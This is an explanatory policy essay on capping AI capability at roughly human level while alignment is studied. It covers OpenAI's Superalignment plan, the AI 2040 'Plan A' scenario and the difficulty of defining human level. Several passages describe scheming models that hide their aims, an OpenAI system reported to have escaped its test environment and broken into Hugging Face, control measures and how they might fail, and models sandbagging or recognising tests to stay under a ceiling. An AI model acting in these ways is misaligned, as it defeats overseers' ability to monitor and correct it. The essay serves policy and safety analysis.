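# Holding AI at roughly human level while alignment is studied

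## What the proposal is and where it came from

A human-level ceiling on artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposed rule or agreement under which developers may build and use AI systems up to roughly the ability of skilled people, but may not build stronger ones until researchers know how to make the stronger ones safe. No country has adopted such a rule. The idea lives in essays, in one company's former research plan and in a long policy scenario from 2026, and its supporters differ on a good many details. The procedure they have in mind has four steps:

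1. Developers reach roughly human-level AI, meaning systems that do most cognitive work about as well as skilled people do.
2. They stop there, and a law or an international agreement keeps anyone else from going further.
3. Researchers set large numbers of the human-level systems to work on alignment.
4. Development resumes once that work meets conditions the parties stated in advance.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when no one can check its work. Superintelligence is AI substantially better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the frontier moves whenever a developer finishes a better one. The proposed ceiling would set a fixed level of capability that no frontier model may exceed.

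### Why anyone wants a stop

Most technologies become safe because engineers learn why earlier versions failed and improve the next one. Supporters of holding AI at roughly human level doubt that this works for a system more capable than the people who oversee it.

Part of the doubt concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the methods developers use to train current models. People rate a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the answers they rate highly. Raters who cannot follow a model's work can only reward it for looking right. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) conceded that the method depends on human supervision, and that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

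The other part concerns failures that stay hidden. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on AI forecasting, argued in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that a capable system with the wrong aims may conceal them until it no longer needs to, if it understands its own situation. It would then behave well in tests until people could no longer correct it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, likewise expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at levels of capability where humanity could not recover from a mistake. A stop is meant to keep the trial and error below those levels, so that people survive the mistakes.

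The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the third essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, offers a simple model of this. Each developer has a capability frontier (the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far) and a safety range (the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely), and the task is to keep the frontier within the safety range. Safety research widens the range. Developers use risk evaluation to find where the range ends, and restraint to hold the frontier back while the research catches up. In these terms, a human-level ceiling is one form of restraint, with AI labour as the main way to widen the range.

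Nobody knows how wide the safe range already is. Carlsmith treats the difficulty of alignment as a fact that people have yet to discover, and he allows that someone who thinks AI development is safe by default might see no limit to the range at all. Researchers disagree a great deal. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower. The case for a stop therefore rests less on confidence that a disaster will happen than on how hard it would be to undo.

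### From the Superalignment plan to Plan A

The best-known statement of the third step, using human-level AI as an alignment researcher, came from OpenAI. In July 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced a team called Superalignment. OpenAI gave the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then and four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on a vast scale.

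That first automated researcher would have to be aligned, and OpenAI described how the team would do this. To train a system on tasks that people find hard to judge, the team would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, a technique called scalable oversight. It would also study how models generalize from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones. To check the result, it would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in the model's internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and test whether its methods detected the worst of them.

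The next step in OpenAI's plan was to "iteratively align superintelligence". The newsletter issue *AISN 14* explained that the first automated researcher would align a somewhat more capable system, which would align a still more capable one, and so on. OpenAI did not promise to stop at any stage. The closest it came was a footnote requiring a solution to include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. If confidence fell short, OpenAI hoped its findings would let everyone "plan appropriately", but it did not commit to holding back a stronger model in the meantime.

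OpenAI has since disbanded the team, but Scher and colleagues write that its goal, automating alignment research, is a key focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. They also complain that AI companies have published no detailed plan for achieving it.

Proponents add a stop to the ladder because a system that can do alignment research can also do research on making AI more capable. Michael Dickens, in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026), expects such systems to be better at capabilities research than at alignment research, because gains in capability are easy to measure and AI tends to do best on tasks with measurable results. If he is right, and a company builds an automated alignment researcher and keeps going, the frontier may move faster than the safety range. Dickens opposes waiting for human level and wants a pause as soon as possible, but he fairly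 states the two usual arguments for waiting, which are that AI is not catastrophically dangerous until after it passes human level and that human-level AI will help with safety research.

Holding AI at roughly human level combines a global pause with automated alignment researchers. Carlsmith lists these as separate "waystations", intermediate goals that would make the rest of the path easier. The Superalignment plan included automated researchers but no pause. As Carlsmith understands it, the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, favours a pause without automated researchers and would use the time to enhance human abilities instead.

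Some proposals from 2026 do join them. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom asks what timing would be best for people as individuals, weighing the chance of catastrophe against the lives that superintelligence might save or improve. Under many of his parameter settings, the best course is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term many writers use for human-level AI, and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

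The fullest version of the proposal that includes a long stop is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors published in July 2026. They present its course of action, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a forecast. In their scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, gives the clearest short account of the sequence in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments agree to monitor each other's data centres, then set a limit on capability and raise it together through the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems around the level of the top human geniuses and put enormous numbers of these systems to work on alignment.

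Those systems might not be fully aligned themselves. The plan's safety case (the structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use) therefore relies on what the plan calls control, meaning secured data centres that the systems could not leave even if they tried, with AI models from other companies and countries watching them and reporting anything suspicious to people. Alexander grants that none of this would hold a true superintelligence, which is why the plan stops AI development where it does. Early research aims to make the systems trustworthy enough to do honest alignment work, and most of that work follows. The date of 2040 is a guess about how long this takes. Kokotajlo says in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published that the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved. He and his co-authors put the chance that governments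 carry out Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20%.

These proposals set "human level" at different points, so two people who endorse stopping there may not mean the same thing. OpenAI wanted a system roughly as good as a human researcher. Bostrom would pause at AGI. Plan A stops at systems that match or beat the top experts, which is well above what most skilled people can do. It describes these systems running many times faster than people and in populations larger than humanity's.

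### How the ceiling differs from its neighbours

Three other policies often come up alongside the ceiling. A halt stops all frontier development at whatever level it has reached. Pacing slows development without setting a level at which it stops. A permanent ban rules out superintelligence.

| Policy | Allows | Forbids | Waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level ceiling | Building and using AI up to roughly human ability | Building anything more capable | Good evidence that people can align stronger systems |
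| Immediate halt | Using existing models; in some versions, building narrow systems for particular uses | Building more capable general models, starting now | Mature alignment science and other safeguards, or a safe plan for going on |
| Pacing | Continued progress at a slower rate | Progress faster than the agreed rate | No single event; safety work has to keep up along the way |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | AI short of superintelligence | Superintelligence, at any date | Nothing |

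Real proposals can span several of these rows. Plan A uses three of the four policies in turn. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, it starts with a temporary pause on all new training runs while the governments negotiate, then moves to pacing, in which the limit rises slowly, and ends with a ceiling. *AI 2040* calls the rival course of stopping completely Plan S, and concedes that the best versions of Plan S resemble Plan A, since they also expect the stop to end. It says the choice between the two depends on whether a US-China deal would last, and on whether building somewhat more capable systems under the deal would make alignment research easier or only add danger.

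The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI belongs in the second row. It would halt progress before anyone builds AGI capable of automating AI research, and so before the third step of the ceiling could properly begin. The halt is also temporary, and one condition for lifting it might be that the alignment field has a years-long record of solving the problems it sets itself. The public statement on superintelligence that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025 calls for a prohibition only until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, so it does not clearly belong in the fourth row. It also does not specify how capable AI may become in the meantime.

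A permanent ban differs more fundamentally, in its aim. Carlsmith calls it "victory" if people avoid losing control of AI and gain the main benefits of superintelligence, and "costly non-failure" if they keep control but give up some of those benefits. A permanent ban accepts costly non-failure, while the ceiling aims for victory. However, the ceiling would become a ban in practice if the conditions for lifting it were never met.

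### Where frontier models stand in late 2026

A ceiling on AI capability differs from a halt only while the most capable models are below the ceiling, and as of October 2026 that gap is hard to see. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which here means the length of coding task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but cautioned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. In July, an OpenAI system under test used previously unknown security flaws to escape its test environment and break into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo regards the attack as a real-world combination of behaviours that researchers had already seen separately. Dickens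 notes that recent models have improved less at writing or philosophy than at mathematics and coding. A ceiling at the level of skilled people might therefore already limit models' software abilities. The ceiling could instead be set at the automation of AI research. Independent forecasts that Scher and colleagues collected in 2025 had median dates for this from 2028 to 2033, and Kokotajlo's median for full automation is the end of 2028. Astral Codex Ten reports that the equipment for monitoring data centres under such a deal would take one to two years to get ready, so if Kokotajlo's date is right, governments that want to stop at that point would have to start work on it now.

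## Why stop at human level rather than sooner or later

Stopping at any point would give researchers more time to work on alignment. Some people would wait until AI reaches human level because they think an extra year would be more useful then than now. Researchers would have better systems to study and AI labour to help them. Others would stop now because they doubt that anyone could still stop by then.

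### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) starts from two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI systems speed up the development of still better ones. In the safety loop, people get safe access to better AI systems and use them to become better at handling the next ones. Carlsmith most fears that the capabilities loop will take off while alignment still depends on human researchers, who are few and slow. They would run out of time unless alignment needs very little work.

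He therefore wants the safety loop running early. In what he calls the "AI for AI safety sweet spot", AI systems do a great deal of good safety work but cannot do catastrophic harm, even with what their own research makes possible. A human-level ceiling is an attempt to keep AI in that range.

Carlsmith's milestone is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Jan Leike. It means AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith argues that people lose nothing in principle by aiming for this first, because building an MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and then have its help with the rest. They might also be able to build the MVP even if they couldn't build an aligned superintelligence directly.

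This argument compares only how hard the two routes are. The same system could also drive the capabilities loop, perhaps better than the safety loop, as Dickens expects. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that developers can try again after a failure in capabilities research but may not be able to after an alignment failure. In reply to the general worry, Carlsmith argues that hard-to-check work also slows the automation of capabilities research, but he grants that some alignment research is unusually hard to check. He also says that restraint remains extremely important after the milestone, because rushing alignment research while AI rapidly improves itself would be very dangerous.

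Carlsmith's other main objection concerns scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims until it can act on them. To get safe research from schemers, people would have to detect sabotage, stop the systems from holding back their best efforts, and prevent escape and manipulation. He says the idea should scare us. If developers seem to be moving toward using schemers, he would first look for another plan, such as restraint, and would use schemers only until their research made it possible to rule out scheming.

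How long a stop must last depends on who does the alignment research. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, expects that if alignment is hard, human researchers would need a very long time. Enhancing human intelligence biologically would probably take more than a decade. Yet he thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding a stop for only a few years, perhaps somewhat longer, because governments would struggle to police research on algorithms. If he is right about both, a stop that relies on human researchers could collapse before they finish, but one that uses AI labour might last long enough. I think this is the best argument for waiting until AI reaches roughly human level, though it assumes that the AI labour is trustworthy.

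### What waiting would buy

An older argument for waiting is that alignment researchers need capable models to experiment on. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made it in 2023 when she argued against a pause. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They relied on theory, philosophical argument and occasional toy experiments, and Belrose thought the results had held up poorly. She credited later progress to work on real models, such as the use of human feedback to turn unruly language models into helpful assistants. She expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

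Critics answered that the failure of early theory does not show that the newer methods work. A model trained to be polite may only act nicer while its goals stay the same. The argument also applies less well now than it did to a pause in 2023, when researchers had much weaker models. A halt in late 2026 would leave them with today's frontier models, which Scher and colleagues would let people keep using. Waiting longer would still give researchers more capable research assistants, but they now have something to study.

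Belrose also opposed a pause that worked, because she feared that the global government needed to enforce it would become a permanent tyranny. She put the chance of that at roughly 30 to 40% if enforcement succeeded, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from failed alignment at 1 to 2%. On those estimates, stopping at any level, including human level, is more dangerous than continuing. Someone who thinks alignment failure is much more likely, and who expects treaty inspections to be enough to enforce a pause without a world government, would reach the opposite conclusion.

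Other participants in the 2023 debate accepted a stop but wanted it to depend on evidence. Under a conditional pause, a developer stops once its model reaches a set score on standard tests of dangerous ability, and continues only after showing that the danger will not arise. One suggestion was to test whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help, and to stop when the model completed 80% of the component tasks with 80% reliability.

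Compared with an immediate ban on models above a certain size, a conditional pause gives safety researchers stronger models to work with. It should also attract wider support, since most people can agree that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and no company has to give up something it already does. It might last longer too, because clear evidence of danger should strengthen the will to continue it. But a flat ban is easier to explain, harder to game, and less likely to start too late. Supporters of the conditional pause answered that a cautious enough trigger would make the risk of starting too late tiny.

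A human-level ceiling works much like a limit triggered by measured danger, except that the trigger is general ability. The difference matters in 2026 because a cautious danger test might already have triggered a limit. The OpenAI system behind the July attack on Hugging Face showed much of what such tests are meant to detect. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as believing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

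The safe range may extend beyond human level, in which case stopping there gives up better research labour. Carlsmith would rather have restraint apply at every new level of development, with a developer moving up whenever it meets the safety standard for the next stage, so human level would be one stage among many. People want a firm stop at human level because evidence about the next step is lacking. In a June 2026 interview, which Tom Reed wrote up for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said that AI companies' alignment plans might work. But he sees no compelling evidence that they will survive the transition beyond human level, and he thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years.

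### The case for stopping at once

Katja Grace, an AI researcher who favours an early pause, lists the reasons people give her for waiting in *AI pause the case for ASAP* and finds all of them questionable. Besides the two usual arguments, her list includes political worries. Some people think the world has only enough "pausing credit" for a few months and should save it for when it matters. Others fear that if a pause harms the economy and no danger appears, the backlash would make later safety measures harder to pass. The credit argument fits poorly with the case for a conditional pause, whose supporters expect the will to stop to grow with the evidence. A first pause could also leave behind inspectors and agreements that a second one would need.

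*Stop AI Now*, an essay by a former student of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argues that waiting to stop works only if people know where the dangerous level is, stop before reaching it, and keep the means of stopping intact until then. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of being met, all three would be met about half the time. The essay's author is more pessimistic. Progress could jump if someone finds much better learning algorithms, or if AI agents start acquiring energy and other physical resources on their own. Safety tests mostly look for dangers people already have in mind, such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, but a far more capable AI could do harm in ways nobody anticipated, just as a far stronger chess player wins with moves the opponent did not see coming. An international stop also takes time, because Washington has to decide on it, reach a deal with Beijing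 and bring in other countries, while AI companies grow richer and build more data centres.

An immediate halt needs that international deal too, and without much AI labour it may have to last longer. But governments would not have to work out how far AI can advance before it becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They would therefore ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP), about a quarter of their estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They also warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that AI chips spread, supply chains loosen and AI starts to speed up its own development, any of which would make a stop harder to verify. Halting before human level would also leave governments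 with less to control, because once a company has trained a human-level model, they must control how people use it and keep anyone from stealing it, as well as prevent the training of a stronger one.

Michael Dickens doubts that people would stop once AI reached human level. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, he argues that human-level AI would be worth so much that companies and their lobbyists would resist a pause harder than they do now. It would also, he says, help people violate a pause. If someone in a garage can use the latest model to do AI research that once took a team of PhDs, inspectors will have trouble finding that person.

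Some people want the more careful companies to race ahead and then use their lead to work on safety at the last minute, when AI can help most. Dickens doubts that the companies' leaders would weigh the risks rationally at that point. Stopping would certainly hurt profits, and a rival might build the dangerous system anyway, while the disaster from continuing would be only a possibility. He adds that AI labour, which is cheaper and faster than people and can be copied by anyone, might change society so much that a plan made beforehand may no longer fit.

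Dickens notes, however, that the public already dislikes AI, and that if AI starts taking jobs, the anger might create enough political will to outweigh the economic temptation to continue. He hopes so, but still wants to try for a pause now. Carlsmith also expects political will to change as AI affects more people, and thinks AI labour could help build better tools for monitoring compute. But he gives one reason to pause earlier, which is that advanced AI may put biological weapons within reach of more people, making the world more dangerous during a later pause.

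### Whether the useful range exists

Much of the disagreement is about which of two abilities AI will gain first. Let R be the lowest capability level at which AI can do alignment research as well as top experts, and D the level at which it could disempower humanity despite the safeguards in place. The useful range runs from R to D. This is a simplification, since real systems do not improve along a single scale.

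Carlsmith expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control would also be able to do alignment research at the level of top experts. If so, someone would probably have a system capable of that research for some time before a disaster, but that period could be years or almost nothing.

Joe Rogero (2025), in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, thinks any AI capable enough to solve alignment would also be capable enough to rebel. AI that beats top experts at AI research, safety work and philosophy, and runs very fast in many copies, might already be able to take over. He also thinks it would become aware of its own motives. Human instructions contain conflicts and ambiguities that the system has to resolve, and Rogero expects a system smart enough to solve alignment to wonder why it should.

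In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher whose thought experiment Rogero was criticising, agreed that such systems would be a serious threat and hard to control while people used them. He also agreed that AI too weak to rebel could not fully automate safety work, because handing over the whole job would almost by definition give it the power to take over. But he thinks weaker systems could do a lot of helpful work under control. For the full job, he relies on systems that could rebel but are not motivated to. He believes AI only just capable enough for the handover may be much easier to align than AI far more capable than people. Rogero disagrees, arguing that developers cannot engineer specific goals into either weak or strong systems.

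For full automation, the range between R and D may not exist, and safety would then depend on the systems' goals. The case is better for partial help, because people can use weaker systems for experiments whose results they can check, which lowers R for that work, and better security raises D. But if alignment needs genius-level breakthroughs, as Simon Lermen suggested in the same discussion, R rises again and the range shrinks. Today's models already complete long coding tasks, which make up much of experimental research, and they have not disempowered anyone, which suggests that some version of the range exists now. The July escape suggests that the upper end of this range depends heavily on security that has already failed once.

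Even a wide range would be of little use if people could not tell when they were leaving it. A system that deliberately underperforms on tests could be past D while appearing well below it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even research agents with no intention of sabotage could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments, because people find much of alignment research hard to supervise. This uncertainty is a reason to set the ceiling below the best estimate of D, even if some research is lost, because governments can raise a ceiling that is too low but may not survive one that is too high. They may not have much room to do so. Dickens notes that by the time a pause has political support and rules, "as soon as possible" may already mean human level.

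## Defining a human-level ceiling when abilities are uneven

Whether today's models have reached human level depends on which abilities are considered. Helen Toner observes in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that AI models keep improving but still do badly at some things, and that it is hard to see why those things in particular. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call such models jagged because they reach expert level at many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. A ceiling requires a yes-or-no judgment about whether a jagged model has reached human level, and reasonable ways of making that judgment give opposite answers for the same model.

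### One model, opposite verdicts

A hypothetical model scores 3.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 on five abilities, where 1.0 is the level of a competent professional, and a law bans any model above 1.0. The model is illegal if the law uses its highest score or its mean, which is 1.26, but legal by a wide margin if the law uses its lowest score.

Other averages fall in between. The geometric mean multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root. The harmonic mean divides five by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. A weak ability lowers both of these more than it lowers the ordinary mean. The choice of average matters for real models too. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, scored OpenAI's GPT-5 on ten abilities, with 100% standing for a well-educated adult, and took the ordinary mean. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied the stricter averages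 to the same scores.

| What the rule goes by | Invented model (limit 1.0) | Verdict | GPT-5 (adult = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ability | 3.0 | Banned | 100 |
| Ordinary mean | 1.26 | Banned | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 0.88 | Allowed | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.58 | Allowed | 0 |
| Lowest ability | 0.2 | Allowed | 0 |

Even the score of 16 is generous, because GPT-5 scored zero at storing new long-term memories and a single zero makes any geometric mean zero. Fourati replaced the zero with a tiny positive number. Fourati also simulated a model with the same profile except for a memory score of 30%. The ordinary mean rises by only three points, but the geometric mean rises from 16 to about 55. With a ceiling defined by the geometric mean, adding one component could bring a model most of the way to the ceiling.

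The result also depends on how the abilities are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues weight them equally but acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable. In the invented example, if the weakest ability counts for 40% and the others for 15% each, the mean drops to 0.995 and the model becomes legal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a theoretical definition of progress, based on a hypothetical score for expected performance across all computable tasks. That score is also an average, so strength at some tasks makes up for weakness at others.

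Many scales also stop at human level. On the scale Hendrycks and colleagues use, a model that far outdoes educated adults at mathematics gets the same full marks as one that just matches them. Capping the invented model's scores at 1.0 lowers its mean from 1.26 to 0.76. Such a scale can show that a system has reached human level, but applying a ceiling also requires measuring how far past that level the system has gone.

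Coey's *On Jaggedness* offers a way to choose between the rules. Best-case performance matters more when one success is enough, as with a new proof or drug, and worst-case performance when one failure could be catastrophic. A catastrophic attack requires only the relevant strengths, so if the 3.0 in the example is for breaking into computers, a 0.2 for something unrelated does little to reduce the danger.

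Definitions of AGI often use a minimum rule. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), for instance, a system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family of abilities. This guards against companies claiming AGI too early. In a ban, however, it could permit dangerous systems, because a developer could stay legal indefinitely by leaving one ability weak. A whole industry might do this unintentionally. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that the models it tested differed in overall level but had similar profiles, strong in language and factual memory and weak in planning actions and keeping track of objects. A maximum rule, which bans any system that exceeds the limit in even one ability, would ban a pocket calculator if it covered every ability, so it makes sense only for a short list of abilities identified as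 dangerous.

### Which human

The example assumed "a competent professional" as its reference point. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point because people differ in education, culture and access to tools. It adds that nobody has agreed on a set of tasks or on how much time and equipment the human and the AI may each use.

Researchers differ on which humans AI should be compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. The "well-educated adult" of Hendrycks and colleagues is a more demanding standard than the phrase suggests, because a score of 100% means high proficiency in every area tested, which a college degree does not guarantee. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023),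 by another DeepMind group, introduced the "Levels of AGI". It compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so the comparison group for English writing excludes people who cannot read or do not speak English fluently.

These choices can change the ceiling a lot. Most adults cannot program, so a mediocre coding model is better at it than the median adult but worse than the median programmer. A ceiling at the median adult would therefore ban coding tools that companies have sold for years. A ceiling at the level of experts would be too permissive, because a system that matched a good lawyer, a good chemist and a good programmer at once would have a breadth that no person has. A ceiling at the best person alive, roughly where Plan A stops, would allow even more capable systems.

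The most permissive standard compares an AI with a human organisation. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) plots each type of person by competence and ability to coordinate with others, then draws the smallest convex region that contains all the points. Every point in this region is the average of some mix of people, so the region shows what a firm staffed only by humans could achieve. An AI inside the region counts as "minimal AGI", and one that exceeds the whole region counts as superintelligent.

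Supporters of a ceiling want AI to stay at a level where people can still check its work, and the checkers would be teams of experts with time and good tools. This suggests a standard somewhere between the ability of a single expert and that of an organisation. The standard would also have to be tested directly, by planting errors in an AI system's work and counting how many the team finds.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human intelligence as the standard for AI. It argues that human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities shaped by particular pressures, and that there is no reason to expect the best AI systems to have the same ones. It proposes measuring how quickly a system learns important new skills instead. A ceiling could use such a measure, because a system that learns quickly might be under the limit when tested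 but exceed it a week later.

### Candidate definitions

The Levels of AGI framework sorts general systems by how they compare with skilled adults. "Emerging" systems are equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" systems reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and "Expert" systems reach at least the 90th. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the top two levels as "Virtuoso" systems, which reach the 99th percentile, and "Superhuman" systems, which outperform everyone.

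In the framework of Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, a system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, even if it is much better at the rest. Under a law that allowed Competent systems and banned Expert ones, a model could beat every living person at a third of all tasks, match the median professional at the others, and remain legal. The term "AGI" doesn't refer to a single level. Morris and colleagues think the definition in OpenAI's charter, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, best fits Virtuoso, while several older definitions fit Competent. Classifying systems unambiguously would also require a standard set of tests, which the framework's designers did not have.

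Hendrycks and colleagues adapt tests that psychologists use on people, based on a widely used theory of human intelligence, and give each of ten abilities a tenth of the marks. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57% (Fourati's inputs give 58%). GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage. Newer models have overtaken both. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, since a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also let anyone grade a system by hand and accept that graders may reach different totals. That is fine for a scientific discussion, but a company facing a ban would contest the marks.

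*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) assesses definitions of AGI by whether they could settle a disputed claim that it has been achieved. It judges this approach favorably because the approach draws on a century of test design and compares AI with a precisely specified group of people. The paper adds that although the theory of human abilities came from outside AI, whoever adapts the tests to machines still chooses the weights and the pass mark.

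Burnell and colleagues would report the percentage of people a system outperforms in each of ten faculties, such as reasoning, attention and social cognition, without combining the results into a total. They concede that several faculties, including learning and attention, still lack good tests. Lawmakers would also still need to decide how many faculties may exceed the limit, which brings back the choice between the highest score, the mean and the lowest.

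Time horizons measure something closer to work, and a limit of one working day or one working week would be easy to state. But a model's horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Suppose a model completes half of all 16-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve each time task length doubles. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, which the model reaches on tasks a quarter as long, so its 80% horizon is four hours. Its 99% horizon is about ten minutes. Evaluators usually quote the 50% and 80% horizons, and an eight-hour legal limit would ban this model if it used the 50% horizon but allow it if it used the 80% horizon.

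A business that wants unsupervised work cares about high success rates, but someone planning an attack may be able to keep trying. At a 20% success rate, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success, and the model above has a 20% horizon of 64 hours. So for a rule about danger, even the 50% horizon may understate what the model can do. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) also points out that time horizons measure what a system can accomplish once someone tells it to act, not whether it starts anything by itself.

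A ceiling could also depend on the share of human jobs that AI has taken over. Politicians would understand this measure, but it would lag behind AI's abilities. As Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues note, a system may be able to do valuable work but not do it for legal, ethical or social reasons, and a model that its developer keeps in the laboratory replaces no workers elsewhere. Profit is no better a measure. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as AI that can earn $100 billion in profit, and reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

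### The same model in two set-ups

Even if governments agreed on a test, they would still have to specify how to run it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

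The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness used features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations so that Astra could reuse earlier work. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

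Reasoning effort mattered less than the harness. The technology site TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features and no extended reasoning, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The article also admits that TNW's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with an older model's 7.8% from the standard harness as if both came from the same test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features also tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

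Astra's two scores on this test fall on either side of 80%, so a ceiling set there would have allowed or banned it depending on which score was used. ARC Prize keeps both because one compares models under equal conditions and the other shows how well each model does with its maker's tools. A ban should be based on the higher score, since anyone who wants to misuse a model, or steals one, will use whatever set-up works best.

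But the best set-up may not exist yet when a model is tested. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it run its own code, and Astra built tools such as search algorithms and planners for each game. People add tools like these long after training ends. Burnell and colleagues compare the problem to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator, but they still recommend testing the whole system, including its tools. A law based on their advice would require a new test after every important change to the tools. Where a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone can make such changes, and inspectors will not hear of most of them. The remaining option is a safety margin, which has to be large if two settings can triple a score.

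Comparing AI with people on ARC Prize's games again requires choosing a human baseline. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. It still does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and a narrow scope. If a ceiling relies on a particular human advantage, models will probably overcome that advantage unexpectedly too.

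### When a model fails on purpose

Every definition so far assumes that the model does its best when tested. Evaluators call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging", and a ceiling creates reasons for it. A scheming model might hide an ability to stay in use, and its developer might prefer a low score to a ban.

At present developers mostly have a motive to raise scores, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes inflate their results by training on material close to the test questions. Under a ceiling, a company could instead train a model to fail the official questions while keeping the ability for other uses. Burnell and colleagues want secret questions and independent auditors to prevent inflated scores, and both would also make deflated scores harder to produce. These measures help less if the model can recognise tests. Test problems tend to be short and tidy, with answers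 that someone can check, and real work is seldom like that. A model that detects the difference can behave differently in tests, even if it has never seen the questions.

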